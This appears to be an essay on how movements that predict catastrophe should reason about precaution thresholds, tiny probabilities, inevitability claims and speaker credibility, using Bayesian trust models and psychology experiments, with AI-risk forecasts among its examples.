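The quantity C / (rL) is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost. If a precaution costs 2 and halves the chance of a loss of 100, the threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If it costs 40 and is equally effective, the threshold is 80%.

| Probability of the loss | Net benefit if the precaution costs 2 | Net benefit if it costs 40 |
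|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.5 | −38.5 |
| 10% | 3 | −35 |
| 50% | 23 | −15 |
| 80% | 38 | 0 |
| 100% | 48 | 10 |

A credence of 10% is enough to justify the cheap precaution, so someone who recommends it doesn't need to claim certainty. A higher figure would matter if several precautions had to be funded from the same money. Recommending the expensive precaution requires a stronger claim than "possible" or even "more likely than not." A precaution that cost 60 wouldn't be worth taking even if the loss were certain.

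Most movements recommend several things, and these can have very different thresholds. A group that fears the collapse of a fishery might ask for both a yearly survey of the fish and a ban on fishing. Evidence that easily justifies the survey may be not nearly enough to justify the ban, so whether the evidence is "strong enough" depends on the recommendation. A researcher on AI risk made a similar point in a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. The researcher thought that "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, matters only in relation to particular decisions, and therefore began by working out their thresholds.

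The threshold also depends on r, which gets much less attention than p. If there is only an even chance that the precaution works at all, r falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and both thresholds double. The cheap precaution is then worth taking only if the probability of the event is above 8%. The threshold for the expensive one rises to 160%, so it isn't worth taking however sure the movement is of its prediction.

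This rule treats a loss of 100 as a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1. People whom a large loss would ruin may reasonably act at lower probabilities than the rule implies, which is why they buy insurance even though the premiums exceed what the insurer expects to pay out.

### When the listener does not believe the speaker

Listeners act on how likely they themselves think the event is, however confident the speaker is. If a speaker gives the event a 10% chance and a listener believes it, the listener is above the 4% threshold and has a reason to take the cheap precaution. If another speaker says the event is certain but the listener ends up giving it a 3% chance, the listener has no such reason, and the stronger claim has had less effect.

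The modest claim is still not always the better tactic. Suppose a listener starts at 2% and moves part of the way towards whatever figure they hear. To bring them to 4%, a speaker who says "10%" must move them a quarter of the way, while a speaker who says "certain" must move them only about a fiftieth. Overclaiming therefore backfires here only if it destroys nearly all of the speaker's influence. This could happen, since some listeners may dismiss anyone who claims certainty as a crank, but whether it does depends on how people react.

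A 10% estimate doesn't justify the expensive precaution, even to a listener who fully believes it. A speaker who claims certainty can persuade the listener to take it, but has to move them about 80% of the way to certainty. So movements that ask for the largest sacrifices have the strongest motive to claim certainty, and they also need the most trust.

Another way to win over sceptics is to lower the threshold. If the cheap precaution removed nine-tenths of the risk instead of half, its threshold would fall to about 2.2%, and a listener who gives the event a 3% chance would have reason to accept the precaution without changing their mind about the prediction.

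### Arguing from very small probabilities

The threshold falls as the loss grows. If the loss were a billion instead of 100, a precaution that costs 2 and halves the risk would be worth taking at any probability above four in a billion. It seems to follow that if the stakes are high enough, a movement only has to show that the event it predicts is possible. Many people find this reasoning suspicious, and philosophers have a standard example of what is wrong with it.

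*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, promising to repay him generously the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected gain of 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

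Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted there that he had no satisfactory solution. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that the mugger's offer involves no infinite quantities, so the problem is separate from the paradoxes of infinity, including those raised by Pascal's original wager on the existence of God.

One reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Early in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a one in a thousand chance of bringing back 100 livres but a much lower chance of bringing back 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, remarks that the mugger doesn't object. If Pascal's credence always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This reply works well against a stranger who can name any number he likes, but it helps less against a warning of human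 extinction, because the size of the world's population isn't a number someone invented to win the argument.

Another reply is that remote possibilities may cancel out. Perhaps some other being with magical powers will reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. If he has no more reason to believe in one being than in the other, neither should affect what he does. A movement can answer this objection if it has evidence that its precaution is more likely to help than to harm. If it can show only that the precaution might help, its opponents can usually invent an equally remote way that it might do harm.

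Pascal might also have miscalculated. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about flawed arguments. A probability of one in 10 quadrillion is far smaller than the chance that whoever calculated it made an error.

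People who work on risks to humanity often reply that they aren't arguing from tiny probabilities. A 10% chance of catastrophe is far larger than one in 10 quadrillion. Any one person's contribution is very unlikely to make the difference, but as an EA Forum post argues, the same is true of voting, and few people regard voters as victims of Pascal's mugging.

The comparison with voting is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the story to a pub, where a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. This mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect the fate of humanity, rather than on claims of magic. If the future is large enough, that chance seems to justify buying the drink and a great many other things.

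None of these replies gives a general rule for how small a probability must be before people may ignore it. But the problem affects some movements much more than others. A movement that has good grounds for a credence of 10%, and asks for something with a threshold of 4%, reasons as a fire insurer does. If it says only that the event is possible, and that the stakes are high enough for any possibility to justify its request, it is relying on the mugger's argument.

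### Are the numbers good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using the formula even when the probabilities are not tiny. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they concede that a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications and could lead governments to consider stopping AI development, so they want to know where the 1% comes from.

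An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the process is purely physical. Neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, which has no close precedent and no tested theory behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are guesses, and point out that they vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If a precaution were justified only by a risk of at least 4%, the experts would have been divided on whether to take it, and at least three-quarters of the superforecasters would have opposed it.

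We can't tell from track records whom to believe, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends a precaution when the probability is above, say, 0.1%, because if a forecaster says 1%, an observer can't tell from their record whether the true probability is 1% or one in a million.

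Their objection is partly political. They think governments have to justify their actions to the public, and shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't mind companies and private individuals using the forecasts. They recommend that governments choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. The probability threshold for such a policy is zero, so its supporters don't have to agree on a probability.

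A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, let alone that it would increase the risk, as they also claim. The reader added that a good policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible. This is a good reply, because a government that rejects a precaution as not worthwhile is treating p as below the threshold, and that needs a reason too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. Many people would accept this political principle, but it doesn't help estimate the risk, and it has little force against a precaution that is cheap and restricts nobody.

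An unreliable number can also be good enough for some decisions. Someone who can say only that a probability lies between 5% and 50% can still accept the precaution with a 4% threshold and reject the one with an 80% threshold. The width of the range prevents a decision only when the range includes the threshold. The range for the AI experts in the 2022 tournament included the 4% threshold, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is a serious one in that case.

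Another of their readers noticed a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. The formula uses the probability of the loss if nobody takes the precaution. For an asteroid, this is easy to define as the chance of a collision if nobody deflects it. If people were sure to deflect any asteroid that threatened them, the actual chance of a collision would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect it. With AI there is no obvious way to define the case without precautions, because companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of building them. A forecaster who says "10%" may be assuming a great deal of safety work or none. Listeners need to know which before they compare the figure with a threshold.

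### If it will happen anyway, why campaign?

So far, a higher probability has always strengthened the case for acting. But if a movement calls its event inevitable, people can ask why anyone should do anything about it.

Ancient philosophers discussed this problem as the Idle Argument, which Cicero reports in *On Fate*. Suppose you are ill. You are fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

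The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument. He replied that some outcomes are fated together with the actions that produce them. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. Similarly, if a patient is fated to recover by calling a doctor, the call is fated too. The argument wrongly assumes that "you will recover" implies "you would recover even if you called nobody".

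The Idle Argument confuses the two senses of "inevitable" because it starts from an event that is certain and treats it as unavoidable. But a patient can be certain to recover because they are certain to call a doctor who will cure them.

Marxists faced a modern version of this argument. The *Communist Manifesto*, in a line quoted by Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability* (2024), calls the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable". The Marxist writer John Molyneux asks whether this kind of belief is consistent with urging people to take part in revolutionary activity. Gasper, in *Is Marxism deterministic?*, avoids the problem by calling the line a rhetorical flourish, because a few pages earlier the *Manifesto* says that class struggles can also end in the common ruin of both sides. But many followers of Marx and Engels did believe that victory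 was inevitable, so they needed a different answer.

In the 1890s, the German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler objected to the Marxist claim that socialism was inevitable. He argued that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon, so if socialism were just as inevitable, a socialist party would be pointless.

In *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied that the eclipse example was absurd, because human action is among the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse. Suppose a phenomenon A must happen once a sum of circumstances S is in place, and someone has shown that S will be complete by time T. A supporter of A is delighted and goes to sleep until then. But the forecaster had counted the supporter's own work, *a*, as part of S. At time T the sum is therefore only S − *a*, and A may come later than predicted, or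 less fully, or not at all. Plekhanov thought the supporter had miscounted by assuming that S would be the same without their work.

The forecaster has miscounted too, by not foreseeing that the supporter would stop working. Plekhanov thought a complete calculation would account for the people who stop working when they hear that victory is inevitable and those whom the news encourages. If S is still complete after accounting for both groups, A will happen at time T.

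This answers the eclipse comparison, but it also shows that the revolution is inevitable only if enough people work for it. Anyone who calls it inevitable is therefore also predicting what those people will do. That prediction is hard to make, and it is no more reliable than the forecaster's knowledge of them.

Plekhanov also argued that belief in necessity often makes people more energetic, citing the English Puritans, Cromwell and the early followers of Muhammad. He allowed that it may weaken a movement's opponents, though some will fight harder out of despair. His examples show that some fatalists act, but they can't show that fatalism usually increases effort, because he picked them from movements that had become famous for their energy, and fatalists who did nothing left less of a mark on history. Most of his heroes also believed that God or destiny had chosen them to bring the event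 about, which is a stronger belief than expecting it to happen. In 1988 the philosopher William Shaw judged Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory and the whole issue largely irrelevant to Marxism.

G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history with the methods of analytic philosophy, gave a clearer answer. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) and the socialist site Left Voice both cite a footnote in which he explained that, so far as the revolution is inevitable for Marx, it is inevitable because of what rational people will predictably do, not in spite of it. The New Year's Eve fireworks are certain for the same kind of reason, since people will predictably set them off. On Cohen's account, someone can consistently call a revolution inevitable and say that it needs revolutionaries. He returned to the question in a 1986 paper,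 *Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism*.

Cohen's answer leaves open why any one person should take part, since the fireworks in the same example will go ahead even if that person stays at home. If a revolution needs a million people and two million are sure to turn up, each of them can reason that it will succeed without them. Plekhanov's case is similar, because another person takes the sleeper's place and S stays the same. People may still join out of loyalty, or because they think it unfair to leave the work to others. But the more securely inevitable the revolution is, the less any one person can affect whether it happens, so a movement that wants volunteers has to give them some other reason to join.

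### Which recommendations survive

Prevention makes no sense if the event is unavoidable, because r in the formula is then zero and no probability is high enough to justify a precaution. When people say "it is certain", they may mean "it is certain unless we act", which sets p at 1 and gives the strongest possible case for any precaution that works. But someone who is certain that the event will happen, even allowing for everything people will do about it, has to expect prevention to fail. A movement that campaigns to prevent an event should therefore not call it inevitable, unless it means inevitable if nobody acts. Someone who thinks prevention is hopeless can still refuse to help build the thing they fear, but on Weizenbaum's view, calling it inevitable takes that responsibility away from them.

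Preparing for an event can still be worthwhile if it is inevitable in either sense. People can't prevent earthquakes, but they can strengthen buildings. The calculation is the same as before, except that the precaution reduces the damage rather than the probability. If strengthening a building costs 2 and would halve a loss of 100, it is worth doing when the probability of an earthquake is above 4%. So preparation seldom requires certainty that the event will happen.

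Trying to hasten an event makes sense even if nobody can stop it, provided that its date depends on what people do. Marx gave socialists this task when he wrote of shortening and lessening the birth pangs of the new society. The effort is also worthwhile only if the event is likely enough. If each year of the new society is worth 10, and a campaign that uses resources worth 2 would bring it forward by a year, the campaign is worth running as long as the society has more than a 20% chance of arriving. A movement that says the date is inevitable as well as the event can't consistently ask people to hasten it.

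The last possibility is to shape the outcome, which also still makes sense if the prediction leaves the form of the event open, as Vinge's did. But belief in inevitability can discourage the work that shaping requires. In *Hegel in Marx*, a later lecture, Cohen criticized the Marxist idea of politics as midwifery, in which the new society grows inside the old one and socialists deliver it without designing it. Cohen thought this idea was false and had done great damage, because it excused socialists from working out what kind of society they wanted. It also encouraged them to be careless about strategy, since people who are sure they will find the answer can easily come to think they already have it. In another of the lectures, *Equality*, he noted that classical Marxists had considered material equality historically inevitable, whereas the remaining Marxists were offering values and designs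 for realizing them. Cohen was still a socialist, but he no longer believed that history would deliver socialism, and he thought this gave socialists more reason to say what it should look like.

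## Why would one doubted claim lower trust in a movement's other claims?

People who expect a singularity also make claims about trends in computing, how the brain works and what governments should do. Most outsiders can't check much of this, so they decide how far to trust the speaker partly by how plausible the speaker's other statements sound. Someone who says that the Earth is flat, for example, will find it harder to convince people about vaccines. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offered a model in which this reaction follows from Bayes' rule.

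### The Bovens–Hartmann model

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a model in which the listener is unsure whether a claim is true and whether the speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker always reports the truth, while an unreliable one asserts the claim at a fixed rate *a*, whether or not it is true. Let *r* be the listener's trust, the probability they give to the speaker being reliable, and *h* the probability they give to the claim before hearing it.

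The listener could hear the claim for one of two reasons. Either the speaker is reliable and the claim is true, which has a probability of *rh*, or the speaker is unreliable and happens to say it, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)*a*. The listener's new trust is the first probability as a share of the total:

new trust = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

Suppose a listener starts with 0.7 trust in a speaker and gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. A reliable speaker would make the claim only when it is true, so 10% of the time, and an unreliable speaker would make it half the time. The probability that the speaker is reliable and makes the claim is 0.07, and the probability that the speaker is unreliable and makes it is 0.15. Hearing the claim therefore lowers trust to 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. If the listener had given the claim a 90% chance, trust would have risen to about 0.81.

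The speaker now makes a second claim on a separate matter. The listener gives it a 50% chance beforehand, and an unreliable speaker would again make it half the time. After hearing it, the listener's credence is (1 + trust) / 2. That is about 0.66 if the first claim was the doubted one, 0.90 if it was the expected one, and 0.85 if there was no first claim, even though the speaker's argument for the second claim is no worse in any of these cases.

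Hearing the doubted claim still raises the listener's credence in it, from 10% to about 39%. This is because the listener thinks there is a 32% chance that the speaker is reliable, in which case the claim is true, and otherwise leaves their credence at 10%. A speaker can therefore make people take a strange prediction more seriously while lowering their trust in the speaker's other claims.

In odds form, the formula multiplies the odds that the speaker is reliable by *h* / *a* for each claim, so trust rises if *h* is larger than *a* and falls if it is smaller. An implausible claim therefore lowers trust only if the listener thinks the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable speaker is to make it.

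### Possible, inevitable and bold claims

A listener may well think there is a 90% chance that a singularity is possible. But if unreliable speakers would also say so 90% of the time, the listener's trust in the speaker stays at 0.7. Popper argued that safe claims have little content, and a listener also learns little from them about the person making them.

"Inevitable" has the opposite problem. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a singularity is probable, but only a 5% chance that it is inevitable, and that unreliable speakers would make either claim half the time. Saying "probable" leaves trust at 0.7, while saying "inevitable" cuts it to about 0.19. The fall is larger still if the listener associates the word with cranks, because *a* is then higher. (This leaves out any direct effect of sounding confident, which psychologists have tested separately.)

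A bold claim can raise trust much more than a safe one if it comes true. Suppose the listener gives the claim a 10% chance and thinks unreliable speakers would make it only 10% of the time, perhaps because it is so specific. Trust stays at 0.7 while the outcome is unknown. Once the listener learns the claim was true, *h* becomes 1 and trust rises to about 0.96.

| Claim | Listener's credence in it | How often an unreliable speaker would say it | Trust afterwards (0.70 before) | Credence in a later claim with a prior of 0.5 |
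|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted | 10% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Expected | 90% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| "It is possible" | 90% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| "It is inevitable" | 5% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Bold, outcome unknown | 10% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Bold, known to be true | 100% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.98 |

If the bold claim turned out to be false, trust would fall to zero, because reliable speakers in this model are never wrong. That is obviously too harsh. An earlier paper, *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, models sources that are more reliable than a randomizer but less reliable than a truth-teller. By the same reasoning, if reliable speakers were right nine times in ten, the doubted claim in the first row would reduce trust to 0.46 rather than 0.32.

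### When a speaker's word counts against a claim

The worst speaker in the Bovens–Hartmann model is useless, and a listener who is sure of this ignores them. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed a model in which what a speaker says can be false more often than true. A customer who thinks this of a used-car dealer will take the dealer's praise for one car as a reason to prefer another.

In this model, the listener spreads their credence over every possible level of accuracy, from always wrong to always right. Let *m* be the average. When the speaker asserts a claim to which the listener gave a credence of *h*, the new credence is

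*mh* / (*mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*))

Hearing the claim makes the listener more confident in it if *m* is above 0.5 and less confident if *m* is below 0.5.

Two doubted claims can be enough to bring a listener's estimate of a speaker's reliability below 0.5. In their simulations, Merdes and colleagues used listeners whose initial estimate averages two-thirds (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1). If such a listener hears a claim they think is 10% likely to be true, the average falls to about 0.55. A second, unrelated claim that they doubt just as much lowers it to about 0.45. If the speaker then asserts something the listener thought 50% likely, the listener's credence in it falls to about 45%, so the speaker would have helped their cause more by not mentioning it.

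Different audiences can therefore move in opposite directions on hearing the same speaker. Suppose two people both give a claim a 50% chance, but one expects the speaker to be right 70% of the time and the other 40%. After hearing the speaker assert the claim, the first gives it a 70% chance and the second 40%. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, argue that people who start with different views of a source can polarise even if their opinions about the claim don't bias how they treat the evidence.

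### Do people revise their trust like this?

Psychologists have tested both models. In one experiment from *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 131 people read short descriptions of imaginary speakers and rated their reliability from 0 to 10. They then read a claim by the speaker and rated the speaker again. For example, some participants read that a speaker named Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, and others read that he was a drug addict. He recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Unexpected claims, such as the valium recommendation, lowered the ratings by 1.12 points on average, and expected ones raised them by 0.45.

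When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, expected claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.20, and that estimate was too imprecise to show whether the ratings really fell. So the evidence that people downgrade a speaker for an unexpected claim is weaker than the first experiment suggests.

The third experiment matters more for movements because it tested whether the effect carries over to another claim. Its 416 participants read, for instance, that Michael had recommended one of the cough remedies to someone, and later that he said a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated how convincing the Fluentem claim was, but were not asked about reliability. A comparison group read only that claim.

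People found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Most of this difference seems to come from the unexpected claims. After an unexpected claim, people rated the second claim 0.56 points lower than the comparison group did, but after an expected one they rated it only 0.09 points higher. A bad first claim also had the larger effect in the worked example, lowering the later credence from 0.85 to 0.66, while a good one raised it to 0.90. However, only the difference between expected and unexpected claims met the researchers' criterion for a clear effect.

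These effects are small and come from an artificial setting, with invented speakers and one-sentence claims. The second claim was also close in subject to the first, such as a claim about a yacht race after one about a horse race. Someone who doubts what a speaker says about the singularity might still believe them about unemployment, but the experiment didn't test claims that far apart. But the effect didn't depend on absurd claims. In earlier ratings, participants had found similar unexpected claims somewhat unconvincing but not worthless.

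Olsson and Angere's idea that a speaker's word can count against a claim also received some support. In a separate experiment, hearing a claim from an unreliable speaker lowered people's ratings of it by 0.72 points, and by 1.73 points when the experiment was repeated. But those participants had a description of the speaker to judge by, such as "drug addict". Collins and colleagues couldn't establish that one unexpected claim is enough to produce the same reaction.

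### From one speaker to a movement

In all of these examples, the same person makes both claims. In a movement, different people usually make them, so a listener has to decide how much one member's mistakes reveal about the others. Suppose the listener thinks there is an even chance that two members are either both reliable or both unreliable, because they have read the same books and rely on the same arguments, and that otherwise one's reliability is unrelated to the other's. If one member makes the doubted claim from the first row of the table, trust in that member falls to 0.32. Trust in the other, who hasn't said anything, falls from 0.7 to about 0.51.

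Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in sources that are independent or share a background, and found support for the Bovens–Hartmann account. When a movement presents itself as a community with one worldview, outsiders have more reason to judge its members together. This helps newcomers if the movement has a good reputation, but it also means that the most excitable member can damage trust in the more careful ones.

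### Weirdness points

The social psychologist Hollander (1958) described something similar decades earlier in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*. To explain why groups expect their leaders to uphold the group's norms yet allow them to change those norms, he proposed that members build up *idiosyncrasy credit*, a store of favourable impressions that determines how far they can depart from the group's expectations before it punishes them. Members earn credit by being good at what the group does and through qualities such as friendliness or status elsewhere, and they lose it by behaving oddly. If they run out, the group no longer regards them as members. Hollander's examples of behaviour that would lose a member a lot of credit were growing a beard in a college fraternity and publicly supporting communism in 1950s America.

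Hollander also suggested that a person of high status loses less credit than a marginal member for the same odd behaviour. Similarly, in the Bovens–Hartmann model, a doubted claim lowers trust less when the listener already trusts the speaker a great deal. A claim that lowers trust from 0.7 to 0.32 lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.79. But credit is different from trust, because a group may tolerate a member's odd behaviour for years without believing what he says.

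Wildeford (2014), then writing as Peter Hurford, turned the idea into advice for advocates in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. His readers were effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them held several unusual views at once. Someone who urges their friends to give away half their income, become vegan, have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance. Wildeford guessed that they would do better to choose one of these causes and be conventional in everything else, including their clothes. He warned that the evidence for this was not very strong.

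The model supports part of this advice. One doubted claim lowers trust from 0.7 to 0.32, a second lowers it to about 0.09, and after four it is below 0.01. But the model doesn't support a set amount, because a speaker can earn trust back. Three claims that the listener thinks are 90% likely to be true, and that unreliable speakers would make only half the time, are enough to offset one doubted claim. Platitudes don't restore trust, because unreliable speakers say them too.

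Critics in the comments pointed out that sharing an unorthodox belief with someone can make them more willing to listen on other subjects. This follows from the formula. Suppose a listener is 90% confident of something that hardly anyone else believes, and thinks an unreliable speaker would say it only 10% of the time. Hearing it raises their trust from 0.7 to about 0.95, far more than any conventional opinion could. The claim that makes outsiders distrust a movement can therefore be the best way for its members to gain one another's trust. Members who judge a claim by their friends' reactions will misjudge how it sounds to everyone else.

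Another critic thought that the metaphor makes advocates care too much about seeming normal and too little about finding the truth. By 2022 Wildeford had partly changed his mind. He thought effective altruism had gained enough credibility that it could now be weird, and that its weirdness was an asset because it had drawn attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. He was no longer sure that the post had done more good than harm.

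### Does this punish people who are right?

In the formula, the trust a speaker loses depends on how likely the listener thinks the claim is, not on whether it is true, so a speaker who is right loses as much as one who is wrong until the facts come out. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Suppose one of them had a trust of 0.7 in someone who said it would happen, and that an unreliable speaker would have said so half the time. The superforecaster's trust should then have fallen to about 0.10. It should have risen to 0.82 when the prediction came true, but for up to three years the superforecaster would have had little reason to listen to someone who was right about this and perhaps about other things.

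The superforecaster's reasoning would have been sound. About nine in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated listener considers 10% likely are false, and the listener can't yet tell which speaker is making the true one. But a listener whose probability estimates are poor will distrust the people who could correct them, and the more mistaken the listener is, the less they will trust those people.

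Simulations suggest that this is a serious weakness. Merdes and colleagues modelled listeners who received ten reports from one source about a single claim. Some listeners revised their trust after each report, according to how well it fitted what they then believed, while others kept their trust fixed at 0.66. When the listeners began with no information about the claim, those who revised their trust ended up with beliefs hardly more accurate than those of the others. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes earlier simulations in which listeners who revised their trust did slightly worse than those who didn't when the source was more often right than wrong.

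The simulated listeners were particularly bad at recognising a consistent liar. They started out trusting the source a little, so its first false reports made the falsehood seem more likely. Later reports matched what they now believed, which made them trust the source more. When the listeners began with accurate information about how often such claims were true, the Olsson–Angere version estimated reliability much better in some conditions, though this improved the accuracy of its beliefs less than one might expect. The simulations show that judging speakers by whether they agree with you is a poor substitute for knowing their record. But they involve repeated reports about one claim, so they don't directly test what happens when a movement makes many different claims.

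Merdes and colleagues contrast this with revising trust according to outcomes, as when people compare a forecaster's old predictions with what happened. A contested prediction about 2045 has no outcome yet, so outsiders have to go by its plausibility or by the speaker's record on other questions.

This also gives speakers a reason to say what their audience already thinks. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) notes that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used the same kind of Bayesian listener to study media bias. If readers judge a newspaper's quality by how plausible its stories sound, the newspaper has a motive to leave out implausible stories, even true ones. A movement can gain credibility in the same way, but its audience will learn less from it.

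### What arguments can do

A speaker who gives an argument, instead of only asserting the claim as in the examples so far, may raise the listener's credence in it before the listener judges the speaker. If a good argument brings the doubted claim from 10% to 40%, trust falls from 0.7 to 0.65, rather than to 0.32. This works to the extent that the listener can assess the argument without relying on the speaker. A listener can check a mathematical proof, at least in principle, but when an argument extrapolates from the falling price of computing, the listener has to trust that the figures are right and that the speaker hasn't left out any that don't fit.

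A distrusted speaker is at a disadvantage even with a good argument. Hahn, Harris and Corner examined this in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, using messages about an imaginary sports drink. According to Collins and colleagues, the messages gave either facts and figures or anonymous opinions, and came from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. Studies of this kind have found that a strong argument from a reliable source is more convincing than the sum of their separate effects. Listeners also have to be willing to evaluate the argument. In an experiment by Richard Petty and colleagues (1981), people went by the strength of the arguments when the issue affected them personally and by the source when it didn't. Many people presumably feel that a singularity in 2045 doesn't affect them much, so they would probably judge claims about it by their source.

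A movement can gain more credibility from surprising claims that people can check now. Suppose a listener gives such a claim a 10% chance, thinks an unreliable speaker would hardly ever make it, and then finds that it is true. As with the bold prediction, trust rises from 0.7 to 0.96. If the same speaker then makes the doubted claim about the distant future, trust falls only to 0.82, still above where it started. The order of the claims doesn't change the arithmetic, but it probably matters in practice, because a listener who has already dismissed the speaker as a crank is unlikely to check anything.

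## Do listeners reward confidence, and what happens when it proves misplaced?

In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a speaker who calls an event inevitable loses trust because listeners think the claim is unlikely to be true. The model leaves out the effect of sounding sure, which can increase trust. People often take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, at least until they find out the speaker was wrong.

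### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) explains that the advisers always agreed on which way a stock would move, and both were right about 18 of 24 stocks, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points. If the first put the chance of a rise at 65%, the second said 80%.

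Two thirds of the students in a study of financial advisers would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed to the students and, in the last of three experiments, how often the students thought the advisers had been right. Price and Stone called this the *confidence heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

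Listeners have some reason to treat confidence as a sign of ability. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, note that ability tends to produce both confidence and performance, so the two usually go together, though not strongly. But people can be confident without being able. In one experiment they describe, researchers told some people that they had done very well on a maths test and others that they had done badly, and the two groups then did about equally well on a second test. Other people, who had to bet on which group would do better, chose the confident group even though they knew that the researchers had assigned the confidence at random.

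Another possible explanation for Price and Stone's result is that people compared the advisers one stock at a time. If one adviser gives every prediction a 75% chance, the other gives every prediction 90%, and both are right 18 times out of 24, the surer adviser looks better on 18 stocks and worse on six. But the surer adviser's average Brier score is worse, at 0.21 against 0.19. Someone who counted which adviser came closer on each stock would therefore prefer the overconfident one, even while paying attention to accuracy.

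### What one exposed error does

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when listeners catch a confident speaker in a mistake in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also made an error, claiming that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

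Readers found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was one. An uncertain prosecution witness who had made the error was as likely to persuade readers to convict as a confident witness who had made none.

Only about a dozen people read each version, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence. In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident, one confidently and the other with some doubt. At first, people believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, people believed the less confident witness more.

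This second error had nothing to do with how the accident happened, but it still changed whom people believed about it. Both witnesses had made a mistake, and the damage to their credibility depended on how sure they had sounded. The researchers compared the effect to a clock that strikes thirteen, which makes people doubt the other twelve strokes. Collins and colleagues similarly found that an unexpected claim made a speaker's next claim less convincing.

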